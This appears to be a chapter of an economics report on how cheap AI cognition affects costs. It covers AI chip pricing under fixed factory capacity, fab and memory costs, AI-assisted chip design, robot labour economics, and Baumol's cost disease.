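Gas turbine makers with four years of orders have little reason to cut prices when their engineering gets cheaper, and chipmakers are in much the same position. When capacity is fixed, meaning factories already run at full output and can't add more for months or years, the price depends on what buyers will pay for the available supply, and sellers keep whatever they save on design or production.

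Suppose the world's factories can make 100,000 AI chips a month. Buyers would take that many at $35,000 each, or 150,000 at $25,000. If AI lowers the cost of producing each chip by $2,000, the price stays at $35,000 because the factories still can't make more chips. Expanding factory capacity by half would lower the price to $25,000.

### Where the price of an AI chip goes

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and pays other companies to make them. Its B200 accelerator belongs to the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips are now replacing. Epoch AI estimated the chip's manufacturing cost in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

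The estimate leaves out research and design. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that developing Blackwell had cost roughly $10 billion. The table divides that by 4.75 million chips, the midpoint of the range Epoch AI uses for Blackwell shipments, and uses an assumed price of $35,000 per chip.

| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
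| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 3% |
| Logic chips | $900 | 3% |
| Circuit board, power parts and assembly | $500 | 1% |
| Research and design | $2,100 | 6% |
| Remaining gross margin | $26,500 | 76% |
| Total | $35,000 | 100% |

The logic chips do the B200's calculating, yet they are among its cheapest parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, charges about $17,000 for a wafer, the disc of silicon on which it prints circuits. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of this size, of which perhaps 37 work. Each B200 uses two.

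If all the research and design were cognitive labour and became free, Nvidia would save 6% of the price and could keep the entire saving. Its margin is lower on the servers and racks that contain most Blackwell chips, and its overall gross margin is around 73%. That margin is high only partly because factories are running at capacity. Customers have also spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, so an equally fast chip from a rival is worth less to them.

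Cheap AI might achieve more by reducing waste. When packaging fails, the memory and logic chips inside are lost, and a loss of $1,000 per chip implies that about one package in five fails. If AI found enough of the causes to cut that to one in ten, the loss would fall to about $420. The factory would also get 90 working accelerators from every 100 it started instead of 80, or 12.5% more supply without a new building. The extra supply could lower the price even when a cheaper design would not.

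### What a chip factory pays for

A chip factory, or fab, spends most of its money on machines. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) puts equipment at well over two-thirds of the cost of a TSMC wafer and labour at less than 2%. For comparison, the McKinsey Global Institute modelled a Taiwanese fab that makes 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and industrial equipment.

| Share of the cost of a wafer | 28-nanometre fab | Leading-edge fab |
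|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 35% | 70% |
| Materials | 25% | 15% |
| Building | 10–15% | 5% |
| Power, water and other utilities | 10–15% | 5% |
| Labour and maintenance | 10–20% | 5% |

In the leading-edge column, only the equipment and labour figures are based on published sources, and the others are a rough split of the remainder. The building's share is small partly because the building lasts much longer than the machines. Equipment accounts for over 80% of the initial investment, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*. Close to two-thirds of the cost of the facility itself goes on services such as ventilation, exhaust and ultra-pure water, compared with less than a fifth for a single-family house (Quartz, 2026).

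Replacing every desk worker in a leading-edge fab would therefore hardly change the cost of a wafer. Cognitive labour accounts for more of that cost through the price of the fab's machines. If a quarter of their price pays for their makers' research, software and office work, that labour makes up about 18% of the cost of a wafer, or about $160 for the B200's logic chips.

### What AI can do in chip design

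Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, test the code in simulation and then arrange the components and wires into a layout that a fab can print. They do all of this on computers, and AI agents have started to do it from beginning to end.

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. Twelve hours later it had produced several versions of the layout, ready to send to a factory. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in the design tools and was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. Some people in the industry pointed out that the agent's AI models had probably seen similar designs, because engineers have published many of them. The agent also needed a very precise brief and reasoned poorly about timing, meaning whether signals cross the chip fast enough.

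Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described a new version that took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models. The accelerator is a more useful product than a small processor, and presumably has fewer published examples to imitate.

Other tests found clear limits. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks in physical design, the layout stage, and found them much better at understanding the concepts than at operating the design software. Those models are several months old, a long time in this field. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (October 2026), agents wrote, improved and tested a processor on a reprogrammable chip, but a person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work.

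Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip design software, all now sell agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that their claims about autonomy vary and that the agents still depend on the older tools. This dependence makes sense because a mistake in a chip costs much more than one in an app. If simulation misses a fault, the company may have to buy new masks (the stencils for printing the circuits) and wait months for another batch. An agent that writes the code in a day saves little if engineers then need six months to check it well enough to trust it.

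### How design cost depends on volume

A company pays for a design once, however many chips it sells. Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* uses $500 million as the cost of designing a custom AI chip. The table assumes that each chip costs $6,400 to make, the same as the B200, and that AI cuts the design cost to $50 million. The design cost wouldn't fall to zero, because a set of masks alone costs tens of millions of dollars for a leading-edge chip.

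| Chips made | Design cost per chip today | Total cost per chip today | Total with cheap design | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $100,000 | $106,400 | $16,400 | 85% |
| 50,000 | $10,000 | $16,400 | $7,400 | 55% |
| 500,000 | $1,000 | $7,400 | $6,500 | 12% |
| 5 million | $100 | $6,500 | $6,410 | 1% |

Cheap design would barely change the cost of a chip that sells in the millions, but it could make a chip for one type of scientific simulation or medical scanner affordable for the first time. Buyers with such needs now mostly use general-purpose chips, which are slower or use more power for the same job.

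Fixed capacity is less of an obstacle for small orders. Making 5,000 accelerators of the B200's size takes about 270 wafers, while the fab in McKinsey's example produces 400,000 wafers a year. A manufacturer whose capacity is fully booked may still serve its largest customers first.

Cheap design also affects who profits from chips. Live in the Future puts Nvidia's gross profit at about $28,500 per B200, so a company that would otherwise buy 17,500 of them could recover a $500 million design cost by making its own chip, if that chip were as good. Eight companies are already designing custom chips for running AI models. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) includes OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, in an overview of AI's role in chipmaking. If design cost $50 million, companies buying a tenth as many chips could do the same. But they would all need the same factories, packaging and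 memory, so those suppliers could raise their prices and capture much of the profit Nvidia lost.

### Lithography, packaging and memory

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. TechInsights' *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump’s Tariff Day impact* put the cost of bringing the newest type into the United States at $500 million, or $604 million with the tariffs of April 2025. AI could help ASML design a better machine, but ASML could not build many more until its specialised suppliers all expanded, including Zeiss, the German firm that makes its mirrors.

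Packaging joins the logic chips and memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Most large accelerators rely on a TSMC process called CoWoS, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 63% to 70% of CoWoS capacity. A start-up with a better chip design can't sell the chip unless it also secures packaging capacity.

Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports that a unit of Nvidia's newest product, with two accelerators and a processor, costs about $38,900 to make, including $24,300 for memory.

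But estimates for the newest systems differ widely. A full Vera Rubin rack holds 36 of these units, so its memory should cost about $0.9 million. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* that Morgan Stanley put it at $2 million, or 26% of a $7.8 million rack. Memory's share was 9% in the previous generation. Both estimates point in the same direction, and the difference probably reflects how fast memory prices have been moving.

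### Building a fab in Taiwan and the United States

Making more of any of these parts eventually requires new factories. Published comparisons of build times start counting at different points, which explains some of the disagreement about how far the United States lags behind Taiwan. Exyte, which builds fabs, counts from permits and design, while McKinsey counts from the start of construction. Exyte's US figure comes from a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. The averages for 1990–2020 come from a study of 635 fabs by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by TrendForce.

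| Measure | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design to a fab ready for production | 19 months | 38 months |
| Start of construction to first production | 12–16 months | 24 months or more |
| Groundbreaking to production, average for 1990–2020 | 654 days | 736 days |

The historical gap was only 13%, so American fabs don't have to be slow to build. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took about five years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* attributes this to labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers, and says TSMC now hopes to get close to its usual two years because it knows which contractors to use. TSMC has also blamed permits and local building rules. McKinsey considers permits a smaller factor, adding a few months, because builders can get many of them during construction.

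TSMC's second Arizona fab was due to receive its machines in late 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). TSMC plans volume production there in the second half of 2027. The company broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026, but has not given a production date for it (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

Better planning could save some of this time. Exyte already simulates plants before building them to find problems early. But a large fab can have 2,000 machines with more than 50,000 pipe and cable connections, and workers still have to make each connection.

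Federal subsidies for fabs under the CHIPS Act of 2022 nearly created a new delay, because they could trigger the same federal environmental review that some energy projects face. This threatened even projects that already had permits and had started construction, according to the Office of Senator Kelly's *Building Chips in America Act One Pager* (2024). Industry officials feared delays of months or years, while environmental groups pointed to the industry's rising emissions, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported.

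The *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2024) exempts a subsidised fab from federal environmental review if work began by the end of 2024, if the aid is only a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants cover no more than 10% of the cost. The exemption applies only to reviews that the subsidy would trigger, so a fab that needs another federal approval, such as a permit to fill wetlands, may still have to go through one. The law therefore mainly kept the subsidies from slowing down projects that were already under way.

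The full environmental review of Micron's planned memory fabs near Syracuse, New York, ended on December 16, 2025, according to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*. Tom's Hardware says reviews and permits held up the project for around five years. Construction Dive reported that a county official blamed the project's latest delay on longer construction times and a shortage of workers. The schedule partly supports both explanations. Construction could not start until 2026, but the first fab isn't due to open until the third quarter of 2030, so instant approval would still have left more than four years of building.

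### How AI made phones more expensive

Memory makers can use much of the same factory capacity to make memory for AI accelerators or for phones and laptops. According to Micron, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI accelerators takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes that could have gone into other devices.

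The market research firm IDC says AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available memory capacity. *Your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026) reports IDC's December forecast that the average smartphone price will rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. That implies an average of about $455 in 2025. In August, IDC (2026) said memory costs had more than quadrupled in a year. They rose because buyers were competing for a fixed supply and AI companies could pay more, not because making a memory chip became four times as expensive.

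The 28.7% overstates how much more a given phone costs, because cheap models are disappearing. According to IDC, the number of phones under $200 falls from 533 million in 2025 to 285 million in 2026. If those phones sold for an average of $130, losing them would raise the overall average by about 19% even if no phone's price changed. However, some phones left that group because their prices rose. The loss of cheap models also hurts the poorest buyers most. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier.

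AI companies are paying more too. Microsoft's planned investment of $190 billion for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028, because new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. After earlier shortages, several manufacturers expanded at once and memory prices collapsed, so this increase may not be permanent. For now, cheap machine cognition has made phones and laptops more expensive, although it could lower the cost of designing them.

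### The physical cost of machine cognition

AI models run on these chips, so the price of machine cognition also depends on them. A Vera Rubin rack costs almost $8 million and draws around 150 kilowatts, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Bill of Materials and the Investment Opportunities* (Boquillón, 2026). The table shows the estimated cost of running one for a year. The estimate assumes that the rack lasts five years, that cooling adds a fifth to its power use and that electricity costs 8 cents per kWh. It also assumes that the building, with its cooling and power equipment, costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years. The last item is a guess.

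| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | $1,560,000 | 81% |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | $144,000 | 7% |
| Electricity | $126,000 | 7% |
| Staff, repairs and network | $100,000 | 5% |
| Total | $1,930,000 | 100% |

Almost all the cost of running a model therefore goes to physical things, and chips account for far more of it than power. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 7%. Including interest, which the table leaves out, would make the rack's share even larger. Power limits AI mainly because a data centre can't open without a grid connection.

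Much of the rack's price is profit, though. Its 36 accelerator units cost about $1.4 million to make. If the rest of the rack cost another $1.4 million, $5 million of the $7.8 million price would be margin for Nvidia and other suppliers. Without that margin, the yearly cost would fall by about half. Competition could eventually remove some of the margin, but the rest of the cost would remain until someone built a cheaper or faster machine.

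At $1.93 million a year, the rack costs about $220 an hour. If it can run 500 agents at once, each costs 44 cents an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that METR assumed for a skilled person. If the agents used a larger model and the rack could run only 50, each would cost $4.40. Training the model and paying researchers add to the cost, but physical costs alone don't stop cognition from becoming very cheap.

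More expensive memory will change this only slightly. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the investment bank Bernstein expects a rack to reach that price as HBM prices climb. That would raise the yearly cost by about 13%. The price of a given level of AI performance falls by far more than that each year, partly because better software gets more work out of the same chip.

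The number of chips limits how much cognition is available. Five million accelerators, roughly the number of Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate, would fill about 69,000 racks and run 35 million agents at 500 per rack. If businesses wanted 100 million agents, they would bid against each other for the chips, and an hour of an agent's work could cost far more than 44 cents. The chips' owners would keep the difference until new fabs, packaging lines and grid connections caught up with demand.

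## Whether robots will make physical labour cheap too

An AI agent that costs 44 cents an hour can plan a kitchen, but a person still has to carry in the cupboards and fix them to the wall. Site crews account for about a quarter of the price of an average new American house, and hands-on work makes up 38% of the cost of the hospital stay in the earlier example. The calculations so far assume that AI can't reduce these costs. If software can control machines capable of this work, that assumption fails, and Altman's robot-built house becomes a serious possibility.

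### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people can pick up a cup without noticing how much their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is much newer, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

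A shortage of data makes the problem worse. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of physical details such as how hard fingers press on a cup. In 2023, Google researchers turned a language model into a robot controller by training it on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Such a controller takes an instruction and a camera image and works out where the robot's gripper should move next.

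Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as an hour of cognitive work. In the paper's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The 92-year figure depends on what looks like a unit error. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips can do 10^22 operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting the units shortens the time for physical work to about 6 years.

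The example also includes only half a million workers. With 50 million, the corrected date is about 29 years away if computing capacity grows by 22% a year, as Bara assumes, and about 8 years away if it doubles every year. Computing may not be the main obstacle, because Google DeepMind (2026) offers a model that runs on the robot's own computer, which has a tiny fraction of the computing power that Bara assumes physical work needs.

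### What robots could do by late 2026

Google DeepMind released a newer robot controller in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Humanoid robots running it worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, picking metal brackets out of loose bins and putting them into trays in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the success rate as 96% and notes that Google disclosed neither the number of attempts nor how long they took. The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said the model needed only a few weeks of extra training, according to 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026).

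In a factory, a 96% success rate could be good enough. Suppose a tray takes the robot two minutes and a person needs three minutes to fix a failed one. The robot attempts 30 trays an hour and fails on 1.2 of them, so it needs 3.6 minutes of help each hour, and one person could look after about 16 robots. But the brackets are rigid and the bins stay in place, while a carpenter handles warped boards and soft insulation in a place that changes every day. On a hospital ward, staff may turn a bedridden patient every two hours to prevent sores. A robot that failed at 4% of these turns would fail about once every two days per patient, and each failure could cause an injury.

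Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general language models could control a simulated robot by writing and running code. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, then ten scored attempts at each in rooms it had not seen. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

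That is close to what Moravec described, but the abacus also requires precise finger movements, so the difficulty isn't movement in general. The pairs of tasks below suggest where the difficulty lies. The light bulb figures are for an earlier Google model and come from humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The middle row is from 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), which describes 20 attempts at each task by GPT-6 Astra with a robot arm. The last row combines results for all the models Artificial Analysis tested, except for the conveyor result, which is for GPT-6.2 Astra alone.

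| Easier task | Success | Harder task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% | Screwing one in | 36% |
| Putting a block in a bowl | 95% | Fitting a puzzle piece into its slot | 10% |
| Fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor | 100% | Putting a dish in a dishwasher rack | 6% |

A robot screwing in a bulb has to line up the thread and adjust to the bulb's resistance. Much building work, such as seating a pipe joint or hanging a door, requires the same kind of adjustment, and so does dressing a patient with a stiff arm. Simulations can only approximate the contact forces involved, and they leave out mud, dust and frightened patients.

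Robots are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF runs 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. Handling soft objects and tight fits therefore looks like an unsolved problem, with little sign of a permanent barrier.

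Speed is another weakness. Williams reports that the first GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is too slow for most work. If a patient's knees give way, a ward robot holding them has a fraction of a second to react.

### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's hourly cost is its purchase price and upkeep, spread over the hours it works, plus control, power and supervision. Dividing that cost by the robot's output relative to a person's gives the cost of replacing one hour of human work. If a robot costs $18 an hour and works half as fast as a person, its owner pays $36 for what a person does in an hour.

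Prices for humanoid robots vary widely. The Unitree G1, the model in Artificial Analysis' simulation, went on sale in 2024 from about $16,000, but versions with dexterous hands cost considerably more. In 2025, 1X started taking orders for a $20,000 household robot. Makers of industrial humanoids rarely publish prices. All the inputs in the table are assumptions, and supervisors cost $40 an hour throughout.

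| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $20,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| Lifetime | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| Hours worked per year | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Robots per supervisor | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Purchase, per hour | $0.80 | $5.00 | $33.30 |
| Upkeep, per hour | $0.40 | $3.00 | $20.00 |
| Control and power, per hour | $0.50 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Supervision, per hour | $2.00 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
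| Total per robot hour | $3.70 | $18.00 | $103.30 |
| Output compared with a person | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Cost of replacing one human hour | $3.70 | $36 | $413 |

The median construction worker earns about $30 an hour. Home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $17 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Payroll taxes, insurance and benefits bring the employer's hourly cost to roughly $42 for the construction worker and $22 for the aide. The middle robot is slightly cheaper than the construction worker and much more expensive than the aide.

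Hours of use narrow that difference, because wards run day and night while building sites usually work one shift and lose days to weather. If the middle robot works 6,000 hours a year on a ward, replacing an hour of an aide's work costs $28. If it works 1,500 hours a year on a building site, replacing an hour of a construction worker's time costs $52. In both places, the robot costs more than the person. On the ward, halving the robot's price would cut the cost only to $24, while having one supervisor watch 20 robots instead of 5 would cut it to $16. On the site, where the robot is idle for longer, a cheaper robot lowers the cost slightly more than having each supervisor watch more robots.

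The table also assumes that a small model controls the robot. General language models cost far more. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) reports that the best of them completes one in ten attempts at the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, with each completed task taking about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. That is $230 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports about $5 per attempt in a simpler test. If token prices for a given ability keep falling five- to tenfold a year, the hourly cost would drop from $230 to below $10 within about two years, even without better software.

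### Robots already at work on sites and in care homes

Most construction robots do one job, such as printing the floor plan onto bare concrete, drilling ceilings or tying reinforcing steel. The bricklaying robot SAM, which reached American sites around 2015, laid 800 to 1,200 bricks a day by its maker's count, compared with 300 to 600 for a mason. A mason still had to work beside it, smoothing the joints and building the corners.

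Brosque and Fischer compared ten construction robots with ordinary crews in *Safety, Quality, Schedule, and Cost Impacts of Ten Construction Robots* (2022). The robots finished their tasks in less than half the time, but the median cost saving was only 13%. Workers had to deliver each robot, set it up and stay with it. A single-purpose robot also speeds up only its own part of the job. If crews spend 100 of a house's 2,300 labour hours on work that a robot does three times as fast, the robot saves 67 hours, or 3% of the total.

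Japan has the longest experience with care robots, because it has many old people and few care workers. The anthropologist James Wright watched a nursing home try out a lifting robot, which staff gave up after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Robots with simpler tasks have done better. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that homes that adopted robots, especially sensors that monitor residents in bed, employed more care workers and kept them longer. These homes also tied residents down less often and had fewer cases of bedsores. The robots may not have caused the extra hiring, since homes that were already growing may have been more likely to buy them, but there is no sign that the homes needed fewer people.

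Most of these machines predate the controllers of 2026, so their record is better evidence about set-up time and staff routines than about what a general-purpose robot could do.

### Building millions of robots

The United States employs roughly 8 million people in construction and 5 million as care aides and nursing assistants. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. If makers build 30,000 in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have built 13 million, one for each of these workers, by 2034. If output triples every year, they will reach that total by 2032. These dates assume that no robots wear out and that none go to other industries or countries. Robots don't have to be humanoid, however, and factories worldwide already install more than 500,000 industrial robots a year.

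Ordinary materials would not limit robot production. A humanoid weighs about 70 kilograms, so 13 million of them would weigh less than 1% as much as the cars the world builds in a year. Magnets and memory chips are scarcer. The motors use strong magnets containing rare earth metals, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply of these magnets. At 3 kilograms per robot, 13 million robots would need about 39,000 tonnes of magnets, roughly a sixth of annual world production. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2025 that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected production of the company's humanoid. Robots also need memory chips, which AI data centres are already buying up.

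### Safety, liability and the wish for a person

Factories protect workers from robot arms with fences, or with sensors that cut the power when somebody comes close. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the sensor is meant to protect. Standards bodies are still writing safety rules for robots that have to balance. Until they finish, a cautious employer will keep humanoids away from people, so the robots could work in a warehouse but couldn't do jobs like washing someone.

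If a robot drops a patient, the hospital, the robot's maker and the company behind its software may blame each other. An insurer with no accident records will charge a high premium or insist on a human attendant. If each robot needs its own attendant, supervision alone costs more than the aide it replaces.

Some people will also pay for a person to do the work. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American adults said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative. Hardly any of them had encountered one, so their views could change. A patient might well prefer a machine for help in the bathroom and a person for company at lunch. Few homebuyers care who hung the drywall, so the preference for human workers matters much more in caregiving than in construction.

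### A few years or several decades

People who expect robots soon argue that control was what robots lacked and that AI companies are now supplying it. By Playground's measure, the leading system's odds of outscoring an older robot model doubled every five months until September 2026 and have doubled every five weeks since. If that pace lasts another year, the best language model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, each taking roughly 3 minutes and costing $12. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027 and that Nvidia expects to release a robot with a partner early that year.

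AI also speeds up the engineering. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model could not connect to a robot dog by itself. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that less than a year later, a newer one completed the human teams' tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest team. Williams expects roboticists to use such models to generate simulations and training data, which would help even if a smaller model ends up controlling the robot.

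Playground's recent trend covers only three months, and two model releases eight days apart produced most of the jump. If progress returned to the slower pace of the past two years, the best system would finish about a quarter of the hardest tasks a year from now. Researchers disagree about whether general models will ever control robots directly. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could both reason and act well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes, and Williams notes that it is too large to run on the robot itself if the connection fails.

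The argument that robots will take decades to spread rests on history. About 4% of American farms had a tractor in 1920, and just under half had one in 1950. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, yet most robot arms still repeat a few movements in a fixed place. But many farmers had good reason to wait, because early tractors could not work between rows of growing crops and farm labour was cheap during the Depression. Farmers also had to buy a new tractor to get a better one, whereas a robot's owner can download better software if the robot's hands and motors are good enough to use it.

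History is therefore a poor guide to how fast robots' skills will improve, but a better one to how fast employers will buy robots, reorganise work around them and settle who pays for accidents. Factories and warehouses could have cheap robot labour within a few years, because the work repeats and managers can keep people away from the robots. For houses and hospital wards, the production figures alone suggest it won't arrive before the early 2030s. Care will probably take longer than construction, since an aide costs about half as much to employ as a builder and a robot's mistake can injure a patient.

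## Baumol's argument that slowly improving services grow dearer

If AI makes desk work cheap years before robots can safely wash a patient, productivity will grow quickly in some parts of the economy and slowly in others. William Baumol and William Bowen studied this kind of imbalance in *Performing Arts, the Economic Dilemma* (1966), which asked why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. A year later, Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended the answer to schools, hospitals and city governments. His cost disease argument rests on four premises:

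1. Output per hour of work grows faster in some industries than in others.
2. Some services can't save much human time, because that time is what the customer pays for.
3. Workers can change industries, so wages rise in the slowly improving industries too.
4. People keep buying the slowly improving services as their prices rise.

The first three imply that the relative price of these services rises. With the fourth, the services also take a growing share of spending and the workforce.

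Baumol pointed out that someone buying an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing those hours. But parents care how many pupils share a teacher, and a half-hour horn quintet always takes its five players a total of two and a half hours of work. He called this a difference of degree, since services can save time too, as when a jet lets a New York professor lecture in California with far less travelling time. But he thought an industry's technology largely determined how fast it could improve, and he expected teaching and medicine to keep improving slowly.

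### Thirty years in a town with two products

Suppose a town has 100 workers, half making fans and half giving piano lessons. Each earns $20 an hour and produces one fan or one lesson in that time. Wages are the only cost, so a fan and a lesson both sell for $20. Over the next 30 years, output per fan maker grows by 2% a year, while a lesson still takes an hour.

Fan makers eventually make 1.81 fans an hour. If wages keep pace with their productivity, everyone in the town earns $36.23 an hour. A fan still costs $20 because it takes less time to make, but a lesson now costs $36.23. The price of a lesson has risen from one fan to 1.81 fans.

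That ratio doesn't depend on how fast wages rise. If productivity grows at a rate r in one industry and not at all in the other, the relative price of the slow product after t years has grown by the factor

(1 + r)^t

The hourly wage is part of both prices, so it cancels out of their ratio. If wages had stayed at $20, a lesson would still cost $20 and a fan would cost $11.04, which is the same ratio. The result does require pay in the two industries to move together.

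Spending depends on how buyers respond to prices. In the last column of the table, when the relative price of lessons rises 1%, people buy 2% fewer lessons relative to fans.

| | At the start | After 30 years, buying equal numbers of each | After 30 years, spending equal amounts on each | After 30 years, readily switching to fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons per hour | 50 | 64 | 50 | 36 |
| Fans per hour | 50 | 64 | 91 | 117 |
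| Share of spending on lessons | 50% | 64% | 50% | 36% |

Lessons are equally expensive in all three futures, but their share of spending grows only if buyers are reluctant to give them up. Baumol expected many slowly improving services to shrink instead. Grand country houses had nearly vanished because they needed so many servants, theatres were losing audiences, and handmade pottery had become a luxury. He thought amateurs would take over some of the cooking, acting and woodwork that people could no longer afford to buy from professionals.

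If the town insists on equal numbers of fans and lessons, more and more of its workers have to teach piano, and growth in total output keeps slowing. The weak-link models of AI and growth build on this idea.

### Why a dearer service can be easier to afford

In the second column of results, the town gets 29% more fans and 29% more lessons than at the start. A lesson still costs a worker one hour's wages, while a fan now costs 33 minutes' wages instead of an hour's. Lessons have become more expensive relative to fans but no harder for a worker to afford. In his book *The Cost Disease* (2012), Baumol stressed that a society whose productivity keeps growing can buy more of everything, including services whose prices are rising.

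Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, show the same thing with a Beethoven string quartet. Four players need 40 minutes to perform it, or about 2.7 hours of work in total. At the average American production worker's wage, adjusted for inflation, those hours cost about $3 in 1826 and $70 in 2010. The performance became about 23 times as expensive relative to other things, but an average worker could still pay for it with 2.7 hours of work.

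This reassurance applies to people whose incomes rise with average wages. A pensioner in the town whose income rises only in line with the price of fans can afford 45% fewer lessons after 30 years. Baumol's 1967 paper was gloomier than his book because cities pay teachers and police officers out of taxes, and a city that raises its tax rates may drive taxpayers away. In the town, though, a constant tax rate on wages would pay for a constant number of teachers, since the revenue also grows by 2% a year. Revenue falls short if wages in a city stop growing with the rest of the economy, or if residents want more teachers than before.

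### What American prices show

The economist William Nordhaus tested the argument in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. For each percentage point by which an industry's productivity growth lagged behind that of other industries, its prices rose about one percentage point a year faster, almost exactly as in the fan and piano example. But the slow industries' output also shrank relative to the others', so Baumol's premise about demand does not hold for slow industries in general.

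Helland and Tabarrok repeated the test on 139 industries from 1987 to 2016 and again found that prices rose most where productivity grew least. The increases were largest in industries with slow productivity growth that employed many college graduates.

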